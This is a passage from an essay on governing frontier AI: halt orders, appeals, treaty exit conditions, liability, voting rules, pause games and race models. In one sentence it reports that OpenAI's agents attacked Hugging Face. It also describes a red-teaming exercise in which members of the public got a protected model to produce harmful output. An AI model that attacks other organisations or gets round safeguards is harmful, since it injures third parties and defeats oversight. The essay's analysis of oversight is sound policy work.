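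Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes the committee's proposal that Parliament create a regulator, separate from the institute, with the power to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services with uncontrollable risks. The institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would set the limits, and the regulator would enforce them. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims, and do so again after any material change. The committee also wants everyone to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them.

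Separating these jobs is sensible because the people who issue an order could not change the acceptable risk to suit a particular case. Ministers could still act politically by setting a very strict limit for a foreign company or a loose one for a company they wanted to attract. The committee also acknowledges that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. The regulator could therefore suspend a service in Britain but not a training run in California.

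As of December 2026, this regulator is only a recommendation. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that he wanted the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four guardrails. One is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, but none of them specifies who would have the power to do so. The Commons committee also wants international cooperation, but says negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.

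### Choosing the mildest measure that is enough

Once the body has its evidence, it should choose the mildest measure that would reduce the danger enough. Suppose that, instead of halting the flagged model, it could disable some of the model's functions at a cost of $200 million and remove 90% of the risk. If the chance of harm were 30%, the remaining expected harm would be about $3 billion. The restriction's total cost would then be about $3.2 billion, so the $2 billion halt would be better. If the chance were 10%, the total would be only $1.2 billion, and the restriction would be better. The two measures are equally good at 18%.

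The body therefore needs to know both how dangerous the model is and how well each measure works. It should also have to explain in writing why it rejected milder options, so that an appeal panel can check its reasoning.

### Hearing and appeal

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objects that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei's outline would make a government block follow "a defined administrative process", according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to him. This only partly answers the objection, because an official can follow a process and still act for political reasons. Amodei would also let an agency extend his proposed wait of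 60 to 90 days, and repeated extensions could turn it into a ban.

The fear that orders could be politically motivated is reasonable, especially since Anthropic disputed the grounds of the US government's June directive. But requiring a full hearing before every order would make the power useless in an emergency. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a few days, and lawyers could easily spend that long arguing about which documents to disclose.

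American courts have long allowed officials to act before holding a hearing when delay is dangerous. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a city could seize and destroy food it considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court let a federal agency suspend a bank president facing criminal charges without first hearing his side. The law guaranteed him a prompt hearing and a decision within 90 days, which the Court considered soon enough.

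An AI body could follow the same pattern. A few officials could order a 14-day emergency halt, giving written reasons, and hear the developer within the first three days. A longer halt would require stronger evidence and a decision by the full body. If the danger would arise only on release, and release is a month away, the hearing should come before any halt, because waiting for it adds little risk.

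The developer should then be able to appeal to people who took no part in the order. The order should stay in force during the appeal because, on the example's figures, lifting it would expose the public to a 30% chance of a very large harm. FINRA's rules also keep an expulsion in force during an appeal, but the *Alpine* ruling suggests that a small developer, which a halt could ruin, would need a faster appeal than a large one.

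Some of the evidence may be too dangerous to show the developer, for instance if it came from an intelligence agency. In such cases, British immigration courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person affected, but generally may not discuss it with them. This is worse than an open hearing, but better than asking a developer to trust evidence that nobody on its side has seen.

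Fast reviews also require staff ready to start at once. The Associated Press reports that the US government's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million for a good engineer, the US centre's budget would pay for about ten people and leave nothing for computing power.

### When should a limit end?

An order against one model can state what would end it. The developer might have to repair a fault, pass a named test and let an evaluator confirm the result. It is harder to say when to end a limit on a whole industry, because there is no single fault to repair. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this problem for a treaty that caps training compute. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed, that some less capable states have not, and that no signatory can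 switch off another's data centres. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies what would count as achieving its purpose. They mostly set out how a state may leave early.

Finke wants a condition for relaxing the cap to have four properties, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy, meaning that it is met only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies try to game it.
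2. Respect for sovereignty, so that a state that changes its mind has a lawful way out and less reason to cheat.
3. Verifiability, so that everyone can tell whether it has been met.
4. Precedent in earlier treaties.

He then grades seven kinds of condition.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
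| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition that Finke grades high for accuracy, but it is hard to measure. He describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have relaxed its cap too soon. Counting incidents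 is easier, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose, and few incidents under the cap would be weak evidence of what would happen without it.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the states could not agree on those conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, so that members could react before an outsider caught up.

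This is a practical answer to uncertainty, but a state that wanted to resume training could refuse both the conditions and the extension and wait for the agreement to end. As a possible remedy, Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the signatories approve the next phase. The treaty draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes leaving much harder. Under Article XV, a state that withdraws must give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them, and other states may still act against it if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. This protects the limit better, but fewer states would probably sign.

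### Automatic expiry or a vote to lift

An order can either expire automatically unless the body renews it or stay in force until the body votes to lift it. The choice determines what happens when members disagree or fail to meet. A developer's rivals could keep a safe model off the market by refusing to vote to lift an order, while its allies could let a dangerous one onto the market by refusing to vote to renew an order that expires automatically.

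In the worked example, requiring a vote to lift a halt looks safer than letting it expire automatically. An accidental lapse on a flagged model would risk an expected harm of about $30 billion, while another period of the halt would cost $2 billion. But the calculation leaves out that expiry makes officials look at the evidence again to justify each renewal, and in seven cases out of ten that evidence concerns a safe model.

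For a single model, I would be inclined to combine the two, but the combination has to be simple enough to use in a crisis.

An emergency halt could expire after 14 days and be replaced by a milder restriction, such as a ban on internet access. The body could renew the halt only with new evidence and a fixed number of times. The developer could end it sooner by meeting the conditions in the order.

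An industry-wide cap raises another problem, because everyone knows the expiry date years ahead. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the time preparing to expand, and that lobbying would concentrate on the deadline. Renewal decisions can also come late. The five-year extension of New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, and Russia later suspended its participation. Raising a cap in several small steps, as Finke envisages, would give developers less to gain from any one date.

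### Who answers for a wrongful order?

A developer that wins its appeal may already have lost customers and months of work. Whether it can get compensation for these losses depends on who issued the order.

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts. After cholera broke out in Haiti in 2010, victims sued the United Nations in New York, claiming its peacekeepers had brought the disease. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), a federal appeals court held the UN immune, even though the victims said it had offered them no other way to settle their claims. Some organisations have less protection. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that the federal immunity statute gives organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover certain commercial activities. Ordering a halt is regulatory, not commercial,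 so *Jam* would probably not help a developer sue over one.

An order can be unlawful even when immunity prevents a lawsuit over it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on the responsibility of international organisations in 2011. Under these articles, an organisation that breaches its international obligations must make full reparation for the injury. Membership alone does not make a state responsible for the breach, but a state may be responsible if it accepted responsibility or led the injured party to rely on its responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, and they deal with duties owed to states and other organisations, so a developer would normally need its home government to take up the claim. That government may be the one that carried out the order, in which case suing it in its own courts might be more realistic.

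Companies can sue the European Union for damages in its own courts, but winning is hard. In 2001, the European Commission prohibited a merger between two French electrical companies, Schneider and Legrand. A court annulled the decision the next year because the Commission had violated Schneider's right to be heard. Schneider, which had meanwhile agreed to sell Legrand, claimed more than €1.6 billion in damages. In 2009, the Court of Justice allowed it to recover only some of the costs of taking part in the renewed merger review.

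A private body's liability depends on its legal status. American courts have given securities self-regulatory organizations absolute immunity from damages for their regulatory work, and Congress could give an AI body the same protection. A developer consortium without public powers would have no such immunity. Its members could agree to limit their claims against it, but customers could still sue, and a mistaken halt could also lead to triple damages under competition law. The risk of lawsuits might deter the consortium from stopping a dangerous model.

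A treaty or statute could avoid both extremes by distinguishing mistaken orders from wrongful ones. An order is mistaken if the body followed its rules on reasonable evidence and the model turned out to be safe. It is wrongful if the body had no valid trigger, hid evidence or acted to help a competitor. In the example, compensating developers for every mistaken halt would cost an average of $1.4 billion per halt. Society could afford this to prevent $30 billion of expected harm, but the body could not pay it from its own budget. A levy on all frontier developers could fund full compensation for wrongful orders and partial compensation for mistaken ones. A developer that withheld evidence that would have cleared its model should receive nothing for the time this added to the halt.

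## How the members decide

However clear the conditions for an order are, members will sometimes misjudge a model and either stop a safe one or fail to stop a dangerous one. The decision rule (the number and weight of votes an order needs, including any veto) affects how often they make each mistake. If an order needs fewer votes, the body will stop more dangerous models but also more safe ones.

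### Five members vote on a halt

Suppose five members study a model separately and then vote on whether to halt it. When a halt is warranted, each votes for it with probability 0.7. When it is not, each still votes for it with probability 0.2. If an order needs at least *k* votes from *n* members, and each member votes for it with probability *p*, the binomial formula gives the chance that it passes:

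P = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), adding the terms from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. If a halt is warranted and requires at least three of five votes, the sum is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵, or about 0.837.

| Votes needed | Warranted halts that pass | Unwarranted halts that pass | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
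| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 67.2% | $1.0 billion |
| 2 of 5 | 96.9% | 26.3% | $1.3 billion |
| 3 of 5 | 83.7% | 5.8% | $4.9 billion |
| 4 of 5 | 52.8% | 0.7% | $13.9 billion |
| 5 of 5 | 16.8% | 0.03% | $24.5 billion |

The last column uses the invented figures from the earlier example, in which a flagged model had about a 30% chance of being dangerous. An unwarranted halt costs $2 billion. Missing a warranted one costs $98 billion, which is the $100 billion harm minus the cost of the halt. On these figures, letting any one member order a halt is the cheapest rule. A majority vote costs more on average than halting every flagged model without a vote, which would cost $1.4 billion. But if the harm were only $6 billion, a majority vote of three out of five would be the best rule in the table.

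In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz used the same formula to study committees that accept or reject business projects. In their model, majority rule is best if members make both kinds of mistake equally often and a project picked at random would break even. Neither condition is likely to hold for frontier models. They also found that a larger committee should require more votes, but fewer additional votes than additional seats.

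An order may also need approval from a second body, as when an industry body recommends a halt and a public supervisor decides. If the supervisor is as accurate as one member and judges independently, requiring both a three-of-five vote and the supervisor's consent would approve 58.6% of warranted halts and 1.2% of unwarranted ones. If either could act alone, 95.1% of warranted halts and 24.6% of unwarranted ones would go ahead. *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, an earlier paper by the two economists, reached the same general result for companies. They accept more bad projects when any of several units can approve one, and reject more good projects when approval must pass up a hierarchy. There may be constitutional reasons to require the supervisor's consent, but doing so makes missed halts more common unless the supervisor can also act alone.

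### Recusal, and what rivals do to the vote

Now suppose the five members are developers and the order would halt one member's model. A recusal rule, which excludes members from decisions in which they have a direct interest, would remove that developer from the vote. If three of the other four must agree, 65.2% of warranted halts and 2.7% of unwarranted halts pass.

Recusal may affect the vote less than it appears to. If the developer would always have voted against halting its own model, requiring three votes would give the same results whether or not it took part. Recusal still matters for the discussion, because a developer that took part could pressure the other members or learn what evidence they have. To make up for the lost vote, the body would have to lower the requirement. If two of the four remaining members could order a halt, 91.6% of warranted halts would pass, but so would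 18.1% of unwarranted ones.

The remaining members are the developer's rivals, and they may gain customers if its model is off the market. Suppose this raises each one's probability of voting for an unwarranted halt from 0.2 to 0.5. Under the three-of-four rule, 31.3% of proposed unwarranted halts then pass, more than ten times as many as before. A halt order also becomes much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. If 30% of the models that come to a vote are dangerous, about 91% of halts are warranted when members vote honestly, but only about 47% are when rivalry influences their votes.

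If a developer consortium excluded the target's rivals as well as the target, nobody would be left to vote. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the three companies have approached a former White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, to run their planned Standards Authority, but it doesn't mention a voting rule. If the companies let the authority halt models, recusing the target would leave its two competitors to decide. If those two voted like the rivals above, requiring both to agree would miss half of all warranted halts, while letting either act alone would approve three-quarters of unwarranted ones. The power to halt models would therefore have to go to people from outside the three companies.

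A charter should also say which interests count as conflicts. Google competes with Anthropic but also owns a stake in it, so it might support or oppose halting Anthropic's work for reasons unrelated to safety. Rules on conflicts can be narrow. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on sanctions or force.

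*When Consensus Acquits* argues that a unanimous vote, even by rivals, can be the result to trust least when somebody may have captured the judges, because an honest panel and a captured one look most alike when everyone agrees. The paper cites the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court whose rules treated a unanimous vote to convict as a reason to acquit. Following that rule and releasing a model because everyone voted to stop it would be reckless in an emergency, but a supervisor could reasonably look harder at a unanimous order from companies that stand to profit.

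### When do more members help?

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, showed that a majority can be far more reliable than the people in it. His jury theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

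The five members satisfy the conditions well enough, since each is right 70% of the time when a halt is warranted and 80% of the time when it is not. With eleven such members and six votes needed, 92.2% of warranted halts pass and 1.2% of unwarranted ones. Enlarging the body therefore reduces both kinds of error, which changing the number of votes needed cannot do. But if members are usually wrong, enlarging the body makes errors more likely. If rivalry made each member vote for an unwarranted halt 60% of the time, a five-member body deciding by majority would pass 68% of such halts, and an eleven-member body would pass 75%.

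The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this the theorem's controversial philosophical premise. Whether a model can break into a bank is a question of fact, but whether a 2% chance of disaster is acceptable depends partly on values, so members who disagree about it may not be making mistakes. This is another reason to settle the acceptable risk in advance and let the members vote only on whether the model exceeds it.

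### Five members with one evaluator

Independence would be the hardest condition for a real body to meet. Suppose all five members always follow the recommendation of a single evaluator, who recommends a halt with probability 0.7 when it is warranted and 0.2 when it is not. Every vote is then unanimous, so the body orders a halt with those same probabilities, whether the rules require one vote or five.

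Members who think for themselves but read the same report do somewhat better. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as jurors are added, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If one test report in ten is misleading, even a thousand competent members who all read the same report will reach the wrong answer about one time in ten.

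A body might try to get more opinions by having several AI models judge the test results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven model families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models gave only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and the panel was barely more accurate than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

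Kohli estimated the number of effective votes with the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Choosing the best models would not necessarily help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, were more likely to make the same mistakes. These experiments show that agreement can be weak evidence when the judges learned from similar material, but none involved people judging a dangerous model, so the figures may not apply to a human board.

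Commissioning a second evaluator with different methods would help more than adding five seats to the board. Hossain and colleagues also found that the best voting method depends on whether nearly all the judges share an error or only a small group does. They recommend using cases with known answers to choose the method. An AI body would have few such cases at first, so its founders should plan to review the voting method after several years of decisions.

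Members could also write down their judgements before they meet, to keep a record of what each thought before hearing the most persuasive member. Discussion makes their errors more alike, but forbidding it would be a mistake because it usually improves their judgement by showing each member evidence the others have.

### Voting against one's own evidence

The calculations so far assume that members vote on their own evidence, but a member who wants the right result may have reason to vote against it. Suppose a halt needs all five votes and your own tests suggest that the model is safe. Your vote matters only if the other four members have voted to halt. Four such votes are 150 times as likely when a halt is warranted as when it is not. Even counting your own tests, the evidence favours a halt by 56 to 1, so you vote to halt. If everyone reasons this way, the votes no longer reflect what each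 member's tests found.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, used this reasoning to model jury trials. In their model, requiring unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may convict more innocent people. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that unanimity performs well if jurors can talk before they vote and a split jury leads to a mistrial.

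*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that under a unanimity rule, many participants voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence. The groups' verdicts fit the theory less well than the individual votes did. Members of an AI body would talk to each other, so the danger of such votes is probably smaller than the theory suggests, but it still weakens the case for unanimity as a protection for developers.

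### The unilateralist's curse

Today, each developer decides alone whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose five companies could each publish an equally dangerous model. All five care only about the public good, but each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. When any one of several actors can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits tends to decide for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

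In their model, each actor's estimate equals the true value of the action plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one actor has about a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, even if none of them is selfish or biased. As the group grows, the average estimate becomes more accurate, as in Condorcet's theorem, but the highest estimate tends to exceed the true value by more.

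The curse also applies to halts. If any one of five members can stop a model, the most alarmed member decides, and 67.2% of unwarranted halts pass, the same figure as for mistaken publication. If all five must agree, the least alarmed member can block a halt, and the body misses 83.2% of warranted halts. Bostrom and colleagues describe blocking as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed", and give the Security Council veto as an example. The curse is milder when someone can undo the action. The body can lift a halt, but nobody can recall published weights, so letting a single developer publish is more dangerous than letting a single member halt a model.

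Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Actors can share their evidence, or each can demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In another version of their model, the best minimum for that expected benefit is 0.54 standard deviations above zero with two actors and 1 standard deviation with four. The actors can also hold a majority vote and accept the result even if they still disagree with it.

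Who should get a vote is less clear. Limiting votes to companies that can build frontier models leaves out those that decided such models were too dangerous to build, which makes a vote for release more likely. It also leaves out the people a mistake would harm. But a member that intends to ignore the result arguably should not help decide what others must do, so a consortium could reasonably deny a vote to any developer that refuses to let its own models be halted.

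One objection is that lone dissenters are sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. They reply that people may remember such dissenters' successes better than their failures. An AI body can meet this objection by giving each evaluator a way to put alarming evidence before every member. A single evaluator should not also be able to keep a model off the market for months.

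### Other ways to count the votes

The table compares one version of each rule, using the original probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 and assuming that everyone votes independently and honestly. An ordinary three-of-five majority passes 83.7% of warranted halts and 5.8% of unwarranted ones.

| Rule | Warranted halts that pass | Unwarranted halts that pass | Error it reduces | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
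| Weighted votes: one member has three of seven votes, and a halt needs four | 76.6% | 11.9% | Neither, if all judge equally well | The largest member |
| Double majority: three of five developers and three of five independent experts | 70.0% | 0.3% | Stopping safe models | The developer facing an order |
| Veto: three of five, including one particular member | 64.1% | 3.6% | Stopping safe models | The veto holder and companies it protects |
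| Independent panel: three of five outside experts | 83.7% | 5.8% | Stopping safe models because of rivalry | Developers whose rivals would otherwise vote |
| Short halt: two of five start it, three must confirm it | 96.9% at first, 83.7% confirmed | 26.3% at first, 5.8% confirmed | Missing dangerous models in an emergency | A cautious minority, for a limited time |

Weighted votes do worse than equal ones on both errors because they rely too much on one member's judgement. States have usually adopted weighted voting for political reasons. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, early bodies required unanimity, commodity organisations began to weight votes after the First World War, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank did so from the start. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a voting system modelled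 on that of Intelsat, the organisation through which states once ran communications satellites together. Each member's share of the votes would depend on its investment. The United States would hold 52%, enough to win any simple majority vote alone, so the other members could only advise on such votes. The United States may be unwilling to join without that share.

A double majority gives good protection against rivals. Suppose the target does not vote, and a halt needs the support of three of the four other developers and three of five independent experts. Only 1.8% of unwarranted halts then pass, even when the developers vote like the rivals described earlier, but nearly half of warranted halts fail. A veto also blocks unwarranted halts, but if the veto holder always protects its own companies, no order against them will pass. Either state could do this on the two-state council in MIRI's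 draft treaty.

A fully independent panel removes the rivals' votes, but a panel with only an independent majority keeps some of them. TechCentral reports that Hassabis's proposed standards body would have a board with a majority of independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Suppose three independents sit with two of the target's rivals, and three votes are enough to order a halt. If each rival votes for unwarranted halts half the time, 17.6% of such halts pass, about three times the rate for a fully independent panel. The industry members could instead advise without voting. Independent experts may still lean towards a halt, because the public may blame them for allowing the release of a model that later causes a disaster but will seldom notice if they delay a safe one.

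The short halt suits emergencies best. Two members could stop a model for 14 days, after which it would return to use unless three members confirmed the order. If a 60-day halt costs $2 billion, a mistaken 14-day halt costs about $470 million. The OPCW lets a single state start a challenge inspection, but an inspection is a smaller burden than a halt. The confirming vote is useful only if members have new evidence when they cast it. If they repeat their first votes, about 13% of dangerous models will be halted for two weeks and then returned to use.

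Rivals could abuse this rule more easily than any other in the table. With the target excluded, two of four rivals would start 68.8% of unwarranted halts. The body could let only independent members start a halt, and suspend that right for a member whose requests are repeatedly groundless. The requirement of new evidence for any renewal is especially important under this rule, because two members could otherwise keep a model off the market indefinitely.

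## Why members join, comply, obstruct or leave

A voting rule matters only if members accept the result. A developer or government that expects an order to hurt it may refuse to join, block the vote, ignore the order or withdraw. Its choice depends on how much it would lose from a halt and on what it expects its rivals to do.

### Who gains and loses from a collective halt

The leading developer loses heavily if it stops alone, but it may lose little if everyone stops, because it keeps its lead. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November, according to Freedom Bunker, he called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

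A joint halt would keep a follower in second place, so the follower has more reason to carry on, or to ask for a limit that only the leader has reached. While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This shows how much a rival can do in a few weeks, though it does not prove that Google was exploiting the delay. Small companies worry that the rules will shut them out. Brivael Le Pogam of Argil, who distrusts Amodei's regulator, also fears that companies with large legal teams will write those rules.

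Developers of open-weights models cannot recall a model after publishing it, so they have the most to lose from a review before release. They also have much to gain by staying outside while members wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Amodei and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, as opponents all year over open-source AI and China. At a G20 meeting in early September, Huang said governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). An order would fully work only before a developer published its weights, and under Huang's rule a body could hardly act that early.

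A state that hosts leading developers risks losing tax revenue, military advantage and influence over other countries in a halt. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). States without frontier developers give up much less and share in the safety, but many want access to AI first. In consultations before a UN conference on AI in July, governments were the only group to put building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

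Whether investors support a joint halt probably depends on which shares they own. An investor with shares in every leading developer might well prefer a halt to an expensive race, but one who owns only the second-placed company probably would not. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Its shares still rose about 7% on the morning the training delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The rise is weak evidence that investors approve of waiting, because MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding the stock that day, and this forced some funds to buy it.

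### Two developers and a pause

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pause, and we score the outcomes with invented numbers. If both pause, each scores 8. If both continue, each scores 4, because they race and take more risks. If only one continues, it scores 10 and the other scores 1.

Without a penalty, each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Continuing yields 10 rather than 8 if the other stops, and 4 rather than 1 if the other continues. Both therefore continue and get 4, although each would get 8 if both stopped. A penalty *F* for continuing, imposed only if somebody detects the violation, lowers the expected payoff from continuing by *dF*, where *d* is the probability of detection.

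If the rival pauses, pausing is at least as good as continuing when 8 ≥ 10 − *dF*, so the expected penalty *dF* must be at least 2. If the rival continues, the condition is 1 ≥ 4 − *dF*, so *dF* must be at least 3. With an expected penalty above 3, a developer should pause whatever its rival does. Between 2 and 3, its choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to pause. If it puts that probability at *q*, pausing is worth 1 + 7*q* and continuing is worth 4 + 6*q* − *dF*, so it should pause when *q* is at least 3 − *dF*. At an expected penalty of 2.5, it should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to pause.

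An outsider that is catching up makes the agreement harder to keep. If its progress cuts the value of a joint pause from 8 to 6 and leaves the other results unchanged, *dF* must reach 4.

| Value of a joint pause | Expected penalty *dF* | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Below 2 | Continue | Continue |
| 8 | Between 2 and 3 | Pause | Continue |
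| 8 | Above 3 | Pause | Pause |
| 6 | Below 3 | Continue | Continue |
| 6 | Between 3 and 4 | Continue | Pause |
| 6 | Above 4 | Pause | Pause |

Between 3 and 4 in the second case, each developer wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Reassuring a developer that its rival will pause therefore makes it more likely to continue. This is why trust can replace part of the penalty only when the joint pause is valuable enough.

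The penalty needed to deter violations quickly becomes unrealistic as detection gets worse. If evaluators catch half of all violations, a penalty of 6 gives an expected penalty of 3. If they catch one in five, the penalty has to be 15 to give the same expected penalty. That is more than a developer can gain even in the best case, and the developer might go bankrupt before paying it.

Detection of noncompliance is probably still weak. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model, so outsiders cannot measure the delay. The writer still believes the date moved, because a false statement in a prospectus is legally risky. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

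The game also leaves out everyone except the two developers. A company bears little of the harm that its model could do to others, so a pause may be worth more to the public than to either developer.

### More competitors, and what they know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which any number of teams choose how careful to be. They made these assumptions:

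- Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, drawn at random with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
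- Every team makes its best choice given what the others choose.

If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that ratio is above 1. A slight cut in safety improves a team's chance of overtaking the others, but it adds risk only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful when there are more teams.

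If all capabilities are public, the safety level the leader chooses depends on its lead over the second team. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
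|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity between teams raises the danger here. So does adding more teams, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

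Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when companies don't know how close it is. This suggests that publishing progress, as OpenAI now does with its perplexity figures, could lead companies to take more risks. But the model contains no agreements, inspectors or penalties, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes trust harder to build. In the pause game, developers need to know whether a rival has paused, and they can learn that without knowing how capable its models are. Evaluators could therefore report whether each member is complying without ranking members by capability.

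The model also assumes a single race with one winner. But real developers overtake each other repeatedly and can learn from small accidents, so the percentages are not forecasts. The formulas are more useful for judging whether a change, such as merging two projects, is likely to make a race safer.

### The Baruch Plan and the power to block

A collective authority can fail because its strongest members block every order against them. Governments argued about this in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect and license the rest. Baruch wanted violations to be punished without fail, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States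 would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and arrange the controls afterwards. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto in the Security Council.

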